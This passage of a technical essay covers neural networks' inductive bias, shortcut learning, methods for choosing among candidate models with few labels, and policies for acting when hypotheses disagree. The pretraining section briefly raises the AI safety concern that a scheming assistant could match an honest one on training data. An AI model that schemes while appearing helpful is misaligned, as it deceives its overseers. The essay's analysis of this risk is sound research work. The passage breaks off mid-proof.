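Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two distributions directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, stopping as soon as it labelled all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers for 100 test images, and repeated the whole process a million times with new starting weights. Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 examples, so for the Bayesian distribution they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide version of the network.

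There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label the test images, but the same few dozen accounted for about 90% of both the trained networks and the Bayesian samples. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The correlation between the two methods also held for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of gradient descent.

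This is good evidence that training N networks is roughly equivalent to drawing N samples from the posterior, but only on inputs like the training data. In the experiment, two functions count as the same if they agree on the 100 test images. If those images all showed cows on grass or camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule would count as the same function. Izmailov and colleagues compared posterior samples with ensembles on corrupted images, where the two matched less well.

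Even on familiar inputs, the match is only approximate. The 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and an infinitely wide network. The kernel's average error was 1.69%, close to that of the other two methods. But about a third of the trained networks produced labellings that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

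The choice of optimiser, the rule that uses slopes to update the weights, can also affect which function a network learns. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) combined four network designs with three optimisers and trained the networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. In their strictest comparison, networks of the same design started from identical weights and received the data in the same order.

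In 11 of 12 such comparisons, forecasts made with different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs with the same optimiser. Changing the optimiser shifted the forecasts by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but changed the size of that error by less than 0.7%. Portfolios based on the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns before costs, but the amount of trading they required varied by up to 58%.

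One would expect such differences with share prices. The data are so noisy that a simple linear formula slightly outperformed every network, so many different functions fit about equally well. A network's prior before training is therefore only part of its inductive bias, and the optimiser matters most where the data do least to determine which function is learned.

### Small weights and short programs

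The usual penalty on large weights has a preference of its own. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that in one class of networks it amounts to a preference for short programs. The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly and can therefore run any program. Their weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. For functions f that need long programs,

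smallest possible sum of |weight/δ|ᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

K(f) is now the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. With p = 2, the left side is the usual sum of squared weights, measured in units of δ². If the shortest program is 2²⁰ bits long (about a million), the formula gives 2²⁰/20, or about 52,000. The formula becomes exact only as program length goes to infinity.

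The proof converts between networks and programs in both directions. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with a small sum has few non-zero weights. Listing the values and positions of these weights describes the network. If there are n of them, each position takes about log₂ n bits, so the list is a program of roughly n log₂ n bits. Conversely, Musat shows how to turn any program into a network by storing it in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights.

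With a well-chosen penalty, the best possible solution to the training problem is about as compressed as the most probable one under Solomonoff's prior. But gradient descent may not find this solution. Musat also thinks the full posterior under a Gaussian prior on the weights is unlikely to resemble the posterior under Solomonoff's. The theorem is about the limit of very long programs, so it doesn't determine which of two short rules, such as the animal and background rules, needs smaller weights.

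### Does simplicity explain good generalisation?

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that explanations of this kind have a gap. In classical learning theory, training error is provably a good guide to the error on new inputs if the learner chooses from a class of functions with low capacity, meaning a class that cannot fit arbitrary labels. Capacity is a property of the whole class, so a small class of complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. The class of curves sin(αx) has unlimited capacity, even though a single number, α, specifies each curve.

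Large networks can fit random labels, so the class of functions they choose from has too high a capacity for the classical guarantee to help. According to newer explanations, training picks a simple *function* from this large class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

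PAC-Bayes bounds offer a partial answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version based on P(U), the combined prior probability of all functions that fit the training data:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(U) + ln 2m/δ) / (m − 1)

Here ε is the average error on new inputs, m is the number of examples and δ is now the probability that the bound fails. Suppose m is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. If random weights would fit the true labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the error is at most 7%. If they would fit a set of random labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 50%, which is no better than guessing. A bound based only on the network's capacity would be the same in both cases. For real image datasets, the researchers estimated P(U) with Gaussian processes and obtained fairly tight bounds that followed the true error.

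This bound assumes that training picks functions in proportion to the prior, which the 2020 experiment supports only approximately. The bound also doesn't depend on simplicity, and would hold for a network that favoured complicated functions, provided that enough of them fitted the data. So the critics are right that we have to assume real datasets have simple structure. Mingard and colleagues accept this in their 2025 study, where they attribute the success of neural networks to structured data together with the networks' preference for simplicity.

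### When the simple rule is a shortcut

A preference for simplicity can do harm outside the training distribution. A prior like the one measured would help to explain why standard networks used only the digits in the images that paired digits with vehicles. Suppose a rule based on the colour of the ground takes 20 bits to describe and a rule that recognises a cow takes 60. A prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ then favours the ground-colour rule by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, to 1. If cows and ground colour are perfectly correlated in the training photographs, training on them leaves these odds unchanged.

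*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a preference against simple solutions to difficult problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial rule that seems to solve a vision problem is probably a shortcut. The paper suggests training a low-capacity network first. If that network does well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. The network can also help engineers decide how much weight to give each example when they train a larger one.

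This proposal still needs some preference for simplicity, because a learner with none can only guess. It has to rule out the very simplest rules and keep the usual preference among the rest. Someone must also judge beforehand that the problem is hard, since a small network should do well on an easy one. When the correlation is complete, the small network can get every training example right by using the shortcut. No examples then stand out as evidence for the animal rule, though the network's good score would still be a useful warning.

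### Learning a prior from other tasks

Engineers can also train a preference into a network. Suppose they generate millions of small artificial datasets, each by drawing a rule from a chosen prior and using it to label some inputs. They then train a network to predict the label of the last input in each dataset, given the other labelled examples. Its average logarithmic loss is lowest if it outputs the probability that Bayes' rule gives under the chosen prior.

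For example, suppose the animal rule determines the labels in 75% of the datasets and the background rule in the other 25%. Given a dataset with only cows on grass and camels on sand, the network has to label a cow on sand. Its average loss is 0.56 if it gives "cow" a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.16 for 0.99. The network therefore learns to answer 0.75, which is the posterior probability of the animal rule.

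Models built this way are called prior-data fitted networks. A well-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. Once trained, such a network can take a new dataset as input and make Bayesian predictions without further changes to its weights. The designer chooses the prior by choosing how to generate the artificial training datasets. The predictions are reliable only to the extent that training succeeded and the new dataset resembles the artificial ones.

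Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, used this kind of training to study how transformers choose between simple and complex explanations. The training sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. In about half of the sequences it depended on the last symbol alone, and in the others on the last three. Chains of the second kind can imitate any chain of the first, so either kind could explain a simple sequence. The transformers learned to recognise which kind of chain had produced a new sequence, and used the statistics of single preceding symbols for simple sequences and of three preceding symbols for complex ones.

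The Occam factor explains why the simpler explanation is favoured when both fit. With two symbols, a simple chain has two unknown probabilities and a complex one has eight, one for each run of three symbols. Suppose that over 80 predictions each of the eight runs occurs ten times, and each symbol follows it five times. If all values of the unknown probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the evidence favours the simple chain by about 109 to 1.

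The preference still depends on the training mixture. If only one training sequence in 1,000 had been simple, the prior odds would be 999 to 1 against the simple kind. Even after the same 80 predictions, the odds would still favour the complex kind by about 9 to 1. A transformer's in-context preference for simplicity can therefore come from its training data as well as its design.

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older language model that they had not trained. They gave it a prompt with examples that fitted two rules, one that copies the first bit of the input and one that outputs the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule, copying the first bit. This is one small test, and fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, could favour different rules.

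### What pretraining changes

Pretraining on a large general dataset also supplies a prior, but the designer has much less control over it. A network that can already recognise animals needs only a small change to adopt the animal rule. This fits a suggestion by Ebtekar and colleagues, which Musat mentions, to measure the length of programs that have access to all existing information.

Suppose the background rule takes 20 bits to describe from scratch and the animal rule 60, but pretraining supplies detectors for both grass and cows, so that either rule now takes 15 bits. The odds against the animal rule were about a trillion to one and are now even, which would help to explain why pretraining had such a large effect on DivDis. The engineer still needs some other reason to choose the animal rule, since even odds do not favour it.

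Some AI safety researchers think about the character of language models in a similar way. Pretraining on human text gives a model a wide distribution over the kinds of people and characters who might have written a passage. Later training narrows this distribution towards a helpful assistant. If an honest assistant and a scheming one would behave identically on the training examples, their relative weights depend on what the model learned earlier. This is an analogy with Bayesian updating, and the priors measured from random weights cannot test it. Mingard and colleagues (2025) note that much of the recent progress in large pretrained models probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity bias a network has at the start.

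### Asking people for the prior

A more direct approach is to ask people which hypotheses they find plausible. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this under the name "learning the prior". Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. The people who will label the new photographs know what dogs are but can't name the breeds.

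The method looks for written instructions, z, that would let these people label the photographs:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and how probable each label would be if the instructions were correct. Engineers train models to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search looks for the instructions with the highest score, log Prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is a labelled photograph and yᵢ its label.
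3. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge those too, and engineers retrain the models.
4. People use the best instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs. Engineers train a network on these labels and use it for the rest.

The score is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so the highest-scoring instructions are the most probable ones under the human prior. People extend the rule from snow to grass when they follow the instructions. The final network does not have to, because it trains on photographs of the same kind as those it will label.

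Suppose people give a prior probability of 0.01 to instructions that describe a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and one in a million to instructions to look for white pixels at the bottom. With clear instructions of either kind, they assign a probability of 0.95 to each correct label. The table gives scores for 1,000 labelled photographs.

| Instructions | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Score |
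|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog, clear description | −4.6 | −51.3 | −55.9 |
| White pixels at the bottom | −13.8 | −51.3 | −65.1 |
| Wolf-like dog, vague description | −4.6 | −61.9 | −66.5 |

The prior correctly favours the first row over the second. In the third row, the description is slightly vague, so people give each correct label a probability of only 0.94. Over 1,000 photographs this small difference outweighs the prior, and the white-pixel rule ends up more probable. The method therefore needs a good way to express the right hypothesis. Barnes acknowledges that this may be hard even when the subject is dogs, because people recognise them partly without words. She is less sure how instructions could help people with a subject such as protein folding.

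One alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People could then use a part that detects floppy ears without knowing how it works. But someone could attach the note "detects huskies" to a part that detects snow, and the note would seem correct on the training photographs. People have to catch this when they set the prior, for example by noticing that the supposed husky detector receives no information about ears, tails or fur.

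Barnes is mainly concerned with AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Engineers can train such a system only on questions that people can answer. A system that gives true answers and one that gives the answers a person would give may then both fit all the training data. In principle, a good z would let people use the system's knowledge to answer the harder questions themselves. But to compete with ordinary training, z might have to contain about as much information as the network's weights, and people could read only a small part of it.

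It is also unclear how anyone would judge the prior probability of such a large object. If z makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.00004. Real claims depend on each other, and checking them in small groups may not reveal how. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die and makes three claims: the result is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Any two of these are true together with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true. If the third claim is instead that the result is 1, each pair still has probability 1/4, but all three are also true together with probability 1/4, so checking only pairs would not distinguish the consistent set of claims from the impossible one.

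The last step also relies on a network's own inductive bias, but only for inputs like those it trained on. A network can perform well on average on such inputs and still, in rare cases, fail disastrously. If it gives a disastrous answer to one question in 100,000, a test of 10,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while 100,000 uses have a 63% chance of triggering it. Learning the prior is meant to remove the systematic errors that come from extending the wrong rule to new inputs, so engineers would need other methods to find failures this rare.

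## How much extra evidence does it take to pick the right candidate?

All the candidates pass a held-out test on the training distribution, so neither that test nor more data from the same source can help pick the right one. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower limit on the error that remains. Suppose two rules fit the training data and disagree on a share D of the target inputs. Any prediction contradicts at least one of the rules wherever they disagree, so a learner's error rates under the two rules add up to at least D, and at least one of the rates is D/2 or more. The animal and background rules disagree on half of an even mix of the four kinds of photograph, so the learner's expected error is at least 25% under at least one of the rules, however many cows on grass and camels on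 sand it trains on.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 pictures of coloured digits. The correct label depended on whether a particular digit was 5 or more, but in training, digits of 5 or more were always reddish and smaller ones greenish. The networks made no mistakes on held-out pictures, but when the researchers edited a single digit, they gave the wrong answer 26% of the time. This error rate fell to 3% when one training digit in ten had a random colour.

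The extra evidence needed to pick the right candidate comes from labels for target inputs, a person's judgement of the features each candidate uses, or tests on deliberately altered inputs.

### Halving the candidates

Suppose the right rule is among the candidates and every label is correct. If half of the remaining candidates predict "cow" for each new input and half predict "camel", each label eliminates half of them. Picking one of N candidates then takes log₂ N labels, which is 2 for four candidates, 10 for 1,024 and about 20 for a million. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because k labels can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates. In the cow and camel example, a label for a cow on sand leaves two of the four rules, and a label for a camel on grass then leaves one.

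Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses a strategy in which the user repeatedly asks for the label of the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards the candidates that the label contradicts.

With a prior, the user can choose inputs that halve the candidates' total weight instead of their number. Suppose four candidates have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and suitable inputs exist. One label can confirm or eliminate the first candidate, another the second, and a third can decide between the last two. Identifying the candidates then takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 labels, or log₂(1/P) for a candidate of weight P. The average, weighted by the prior, is 1.75 labels, compared with 2 when the user halves the number of candidates each time. A candidate with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would need about 100 labels. The Occam bound contains the same quantity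 as a natural logarithm, ln(1/P).

*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) measures the information in a label as −log₂ of the share of the posterior weight held by rules that agree with it. In the earlier example, the rules that answer "cow" for a cow on sand had a total posterior weight of 0.74. The label "cow" would provide 0.44 bits of information and the label "camel" 1.93 bits. The expected gain is 0.83 bits, slightly less than the one bit an even split would give.

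### Inputs that split the candidates

A label can't always split the candidates evenly. Suppose there are 1,023 new photographs. One candidate labels them all "camel", and each of 1,023 others labels a different photograph "cow" and the rest "camel". If each label halved the number of candidates, ten labels would identify the right one. But each label of "camel" eliminates only one candidate, so if every animal is a camel, it takes all 1,023 labels to confirm it. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* shows that the same thing happens with classifiers as simple as straight lines that divide points on a circle.

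The average case can be much better. If every way of dividing Dasgupta's points with a line is equally likely, the average number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. He also proves that a strategy of always choosing the most even split uses, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many labels as the best possible strategy, where p is the smallest prior weight. For 1,024 equally weighted candidates that factor is about 28, so the guarantee is loose.

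Nowak describes a condition under which some input splits the candidates evenly. Suppose all N candidates label one input "cow" and another "camel", and there is a gradual path between the two inputs along which only one candidate changes its answer at a time. The number of "cow" answers then goes from N to zero in steps of one, so it must pass N/2 somewhere along the path.

However, an input halfway between a cow and a camel may have no correct label. Freund and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which an algorithm constructed images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many of the images contained no recognisable character. Choosing from real unlabelled inputs is usually safer.

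### Wrong labels

Under strict elimination, one wrong label removes the right candidate for good. The simplest protection is to ask each question several times. If labels are wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote over seven answers is wrong with probability 0.003. Ten questions would need 70 labels, and all ten votes would be right with probability at least 0.97. This assumes that mistakes are independent. If the photograph is misleading, asking the same person again won't help.

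Nowak's preferred method keeps every candidate and reweights them after each label. It multiplies a candidate's weight by β if the label contradicts that candidate and by 1 − β if it doesn't. With β = 0.2, a contradicted candidate's weight falls by a factor of four relative to the others, but it can recover if later labels support the candidate. Under conditions similar to those for even splits, the number of labels needed is proportional to log(N/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of picking the wrong candidate.

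### Random labels

A user can also label a random sample of target inputs and pick the candidate with the highest accuracy on it. This works even if every candidate makes mistakes. If the best of K candidates leads the next best by g in accuracy, Lee and colleagues show that the following number of labels finds it with a probability of at least 1 − d:

m = 2 ln(2K/d) / g²

The choice can go wrong only if at least one measured accuracy is off by g/2 or more. The probability of this is at most 2K × e^(−mg²/2), which follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over the candidates, as in the proof of the Occam bound. Setting this bound equal to d gives the formula. The table shows the results for d = 0.05.

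| Candidates | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 877 | 9,738 |
| 10 | 134 | 1,199 | 13,315 |
| 1,000 | 236 | 2,120 | 23,549 |

The number of labels needed depends much more on the size of the lead than on the number of candidates. Going from 2 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the labels needed by 2.4, while cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 multiplies them by 9.

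If one of two candidates is exactly right, a single label can replace the 98 labels. The user only has to choose an input on which the candidates disagree, because its label will rule out the wrong one. Even with randomly chosen inputs, the user would need fewer labels than the formula suggests. If the candidates disagree on 30% of inputs, nine random inputs have a 0.96 probability of including at least one on which they disagree.

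Labelling only the inputs on which two candidates disagree still helps when neither is perfect. Suppose they disagree on half of all inputs and the better one is right on 80% of those. Its lead in accuracy is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 over all inputs, but 0.6 on the disputed ones. Doubling the lead divides the number of labels needed by four. Under Nowak's bound, which is slightly tighter for two candidates, 17 labels from the disputed inputs give the same guarantee as 67 random ones.

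### Query by committee

With many candidates, someone has to find inputs that divide them well. Query by committee does this by sampling. Freund and colleagues analyse a version with two members:

1. Take the next unlabelled input.
2. Draw two candidates at random, in proportion to their prior weights, from those that fit all the labels so far.
3. If the two agree on the input, skip it. If they disagree, ask for its label and discard every candidate that the label contradicts.
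4. Stop after a long run of inputs without a disagreement.

After ten labels, the run in step 4 must be about 180 inputs long for a target error of 5% and a 5% risk of failure. If candidates with a combined weight of p answer "cow", the probability of asking for a label is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when all candidates agree and highest when their weight is evenly split.

Freund and colleagues show that searching for the single most informative input each time can fail. Suppose a rule has separate age thresholds for adult cows and adult camels. A question that halves the possible range for cows always provides one full bit, but ten such questions would locate the cow threshold precisely and reveal nothing about camels. A committee receives inputs in the proportions in which they occur, so its questions cover both animals.

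If the average information per label stays above a fixed amount, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. Freund and colleagues prove that this happens for perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers. When the examples to label are chosen at random, the error after n labels falls only in proportion to 1/n, even for learning a single threshold.

These proofs assume correct labels and proper sampling from the consistent set. *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019) adds that the committee halves the set exactly only if the committee is infinitely large and has unlimited inputs to choose from. Its experiments replaced proper sampling with training from random starting weights, after a check that the resulting perceptrons were reasonably spread out. A committee of deep networks trained this way may consist entirely of background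 rules.

### Choosing a DivDis head

DivDis trains its heads to differ on unlabelled target data, then uses a few labels to choose between them. For each target input, it adds up the differences between the heads' predicted probabilities. The user labels the inputs with the largest totals and keeps the head that gets the most right. For example, suppose two heads give "cow" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 for a photo of a cow on sand, and 0.98 and 0.97 for a photo of a cow on grass. The differences are 0.85 and 0.01, so the user labels the photo of the cow on sand.

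On the images that combine a digit with a car or truck, Lee and colleagues found that one label chosen this way was enough to identify the better head, while random selection needed about 32 labels. One advantage of random labels is that people can collect them before training the heads.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods of training on the target labels, using versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlation. One method added the labelled images to the training set, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. Choosing between two trained functions requires much less information than adjusting a network's weights. But DivDis also used unlabelled target images, so its advantage in total data is smaller than its advantage in labels.

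### Choosing among ready-made models

The same approach can select from models that other people have trained. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) developed CODA, a method that first uses the models' consensus as a rough guide to the labels. It then picks the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. On more than half of 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and on over 80% it needed fewer than 100.

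CODA did worse than random labelling on two tasks in which one class was much more common than the other. On one of them, it came to favour a model that gave the same answer for every input. CODA also starts from the models' consensus, which is a risk when most of them share a shortcut, because the consensus then supports it.

Language models answer in free text, so two answers can be partly alike. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) choose the question on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of being the best. If only the third model's answer differs on one question, two models drawn with these probabilities disagree 18% of the time. If only the first model's answer differs on another, they disagree 50% of the time, so the second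 question is more useful.

Across 23 datasets and 156 models, this method needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) reports savings of up to 71.67% when the questions arrive one at a time. Each figure is the largest saving on any single dataset. These methods find only the best of the available models, which may still be a poor one.

### Looking at what a candidate uses

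A person can sometimes choose between candidates without any target labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a technique that produces a heat map of the image regions that influenced a network's answer, to the two DivDis heads trained on digits and vehicles. Both heads gave the same label for a training image, but one heat map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can pick the right head from this one image. The heat maps for six more randomly chosen images were just as clear. Software could make the same comparison if the dataset already has outlines marking the relevant objects.

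The extra evidence here is the person's knowledge of which feature is intended. The method also works only if the features are in different parts of the image. In the coloured-digit pictures, shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so a heat map could look the same for a network that uses shape and one that uses colour.

### The smallest test that separates two models

Stress tests can separate features that a heat map can't. In a photograph of a cow on grass, changing the grass to sand makes a rule based on the animal disagree with one based on the background, and so does changing the cow to a camel. Making both changes gives a camel on sand, and the rules agree again, so a bigger change isn't necessarily a better test.

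Khanzadeh and colleagues assign a cost to each change and define the separation cost of two models as the cost of the lowest-cost change that makes their answers differ. Their method repeatedly runs the lowest-cost test that separates any remaining candidates and discards those the result contradicts. It stops when no test within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates. If the original candidates included the truth, every remaining candidate then gives the right answer for every permitted test within that limit. Finding the lowest-cost test can be computationally hard. If the candidates fall into C distinguishable groups, some cases require at least log₂ C yes-or-no tests.

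In their main experiment, each candidate described how a trained network might have learned to respond to the digits' shapes and colours. The researchers recoloured digits or swapped them for others, and recorded the network's output. Each edit carried a penalty, which was higher for larger colour changes. On average, 13.6 edits per image were enough to predict the output to within 0.05 for every permitted edit. Their penalties totalled 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen at random. The final guarantee was correct in all 1,728 runs in which the truth was among the candidates.

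### When no candidate is right

Without the right candidate, the same procedure can end in a false guarantee. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks with an internal connection that none of the candidates included, then allowed tests that directly changed the networks' internal signals. At the higher of two limits on testing, 97% of these runs ended with a false guarantee. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about one of the signals, and the method runs only tests on which the candidates disagree.

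Random tests can catch such a mistake because they don't depend on the candidates. Twenty random tests exposed 69% of the false guarantees. If the surviving candidates are wrong on a share ρ of all tests, about 3/ρ random tests will reveal this with 95% probability, so an error rate of 5% takes about 60 tests.

Nowak recommends a similar safeguard for labels. The user uses a third of the labels on inputs where the candidates disagree and another third on random inputs, and picks a winner from each set. The last third goes to random inputs on which the two winners disagree, and the user keeps the winner that makes fewer mistakes there. With n labels in total, the expected error of the final choice is at most √(3/n) above that of the better winner, or 10 percentage points for 300 labels. This protects against a misleading choice of inputs, but it doesn't help if the right candidate is missing.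 On the four-part collages, for example, even the best of four DivDis heads did little better than guessing on the object pictures, so more labels would not have found a better one.

### When every candidate shares a shortcut

Many systems that choose which inputs to label pick those the current model is least certain about. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) explain why this can fail when the model has learned a shortcut. A model that relies on the background confidently labels a cow on sand "camel", so the system doesn't pick the photographs that would reveal the mistake. Instead, it picks photographs with ambiguous backgrounds, many of which the model already labels correctly. A committee of rules that all rely on the background has the same problem, because they all agree on "camel".

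The remedy uses records of where each image came from, such as the camera or the hospital. The system averages the model's uncertainty over each source and selects images for labelling from the source with the highest average. The model is more uncertain on average about images that contradict the shortcut, even though it is confidently wrong about some of them.

The researchers tested this on coloured digits, where colour was misleading in 10% of the images, and on tissue slides from five hospitals. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach 70% accuracy on the worst group of digits and 90% on the worst hospital.

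| Choice of labels | Coloured digits | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 106 | 66 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 360 | 464 |
| Most uncertain images | 736 | 370 |
| Random images | not reached | not reached |

Asking about the most uncertain images was still better than random labelling, although the shortcut made the method inefficient. The advantage of choosing by source shrank when the researchers mixed typical and atypical images within each source, because the records then contained less information about where the shortcut fails.

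## What should be done when the candidates still disagree?

People often have to act before they know which candidate is right, because the evidence that would settle the question is too expensive or dangerous to collect. Suppose an AI system could take an action, and three hypotheses fit everything known so far. Their posterior weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability that the action causes harm is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9 under them, respectively.

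### Four policies

The table shows what four policies would do if the highest acceptable risk were 5% or 15%.

| Policy | Risk used | Limit of 5% | Limit of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest hypothesis | 0.01 | act | act |
| Average the hypotheses | 0.102 | refuse | act |
| Use the worst plausible case | 0.9 | refuse | refuse |
| Abstain or ask when they disagree | no single figure | ask | ask |

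The average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.102, and almost 90% of it comes from the least likely hypothesis.

Following the most likely hypothesis makes sense if mistakes do little harm or if that hypothesis has a weight close to 1. Averaging assumes that the weights are right and that benefits and harms can be measured on one scale. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 but risks a harm of 20. Averaging then gives an expected net loss of 1.04, while the most likely hypothesis alone gives an expected gain of 0.8. If the possible harm is only 5, averaging also gives an expected gain, of 0.49.

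The worst-case policy doesn't need accurate weights, but its list of plausible hypotheses must include the true one. Someone must decide how much weight makes a hypothesis plausible, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. With a cut-off of 0.15, the third hypothesis drops out and the worst case falls from 0.9 to 0.02.

Asking for help is useful only if someone can answer and the decision can wait. If the harm were 20, a system that averages over the hypotheses would refuse to act and gain nothing. If an expert could identify the true hypothesis, the system would act under the first two and refuse under the third, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.66. Consulting the expert is worthwhile if doing so reduces that gain by less than 0.66.

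### When an average matches no candidate

Over 100 uses of the action, the three hypotheses predict about 1, 2 and 90 harmful outcomes, so none of them predicts a harm rate near the average of 0.102. That average is the right probability of harm for a single use, but it has to be updated after every outcome. One harmless use reduces the third hypothesis's weight from 0.1 to 0.01, and one harmful use raises it to 0.88. Treating 0.102 as an independent risk on each use therefore gives the wrong probability of 100 harmless uses, 0.898¹⁰⁰ or about 0.00002. Calculating the probability under each hypothesis and then averaging gives the correct answer, 0.26.

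Averaging recommended actions can be worse than following any of the candidates. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a fallen tree, and two equally weighted hypotheses recommend steering 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right. The average is to drive straight into the tree. Averaging the predicted results of each action is safer. If each hypothesis predicts no crash on the side it recommends and a certain crash on the other, steering either way has an average crash risk of 0.5. If both give braking a risk of 0.05, the car should brake, even though neither hypothesis ranks braking first.

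### Abstaining when the vote is close

An ensemble can abstain when its members' votes are too evenly split. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, turned this into a method with a guarantee:

1. Train n models that differ only in a random choice, such as their starting weights.
2. For a new input, count the votes for the two most popular answers.
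3. Calculate how often n fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven. (If some members chose other answers, use only the votes for the top two.)
4. If this probability is at most α, give the winning answer. Otherwise abstain.

With probability at least 1 − α, the ensemble either abstains or gives the answer that this training procedure produces most often. With α = 0.05, an ensemble of five always abstains, because five members choosing between two answers at random would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is greater than α. The table shows the votes needed when there are two possible answers, and how often ensembles whose members had different starting weights abstained on the paper's seven datasets.

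| Members | Votes needed | Abstentions, German credit data | Abstentions, other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 2.6% to 5.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 1.8% to 4.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 1.4% to 3.6% |

The datasets cover lending, medicine and pictures of clothing. The researchers compared up to 24 single models per dataset and found at least one conflicting pair on 57% of the German credit test cases and on 4% to 10% of test cases in the other datasets. No two selective ensembles of ten or more members gave conflicting answers on any test case.

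The ensembles also abstained on cases that were harder than average. On the German credit data, ensembles of 20 models were right in about 80% of the cases they answered, compared with 75% for ordinary ensembles of the same size, which always answer.

The guarantee concerns what the training procedure usually produces, which may be wrong. If 95% of training runs learn the background rule, a selective ensemble of ten will label a cow on sand "camel" about 91% of the time and abstain in nearly all other cases. Members can also agree for different reasons. Pairs of German credit models shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features, so two models that agree about one applicant might disagree about a slightly different one.

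### How small a weight is safe to ignore?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a rule for choosing the cut-off in the worst-case policy. When several theories disagree and one of them is correct, a majority vote can overrule the correct one. Using the highest risk that any theory predicts ensures that the estimate is at least as high as the correct theory's, but it gives wild theories as much influence as sensible ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep only theories with enough posterior weight, and prove how much weight is enough.

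Let P be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and d an acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − d, the true hypothesis's posterior weight never falls below d × P, however long the data continue. The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior weight:

1. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by the probability that the posterior average gave that observation, divided by its true probability.
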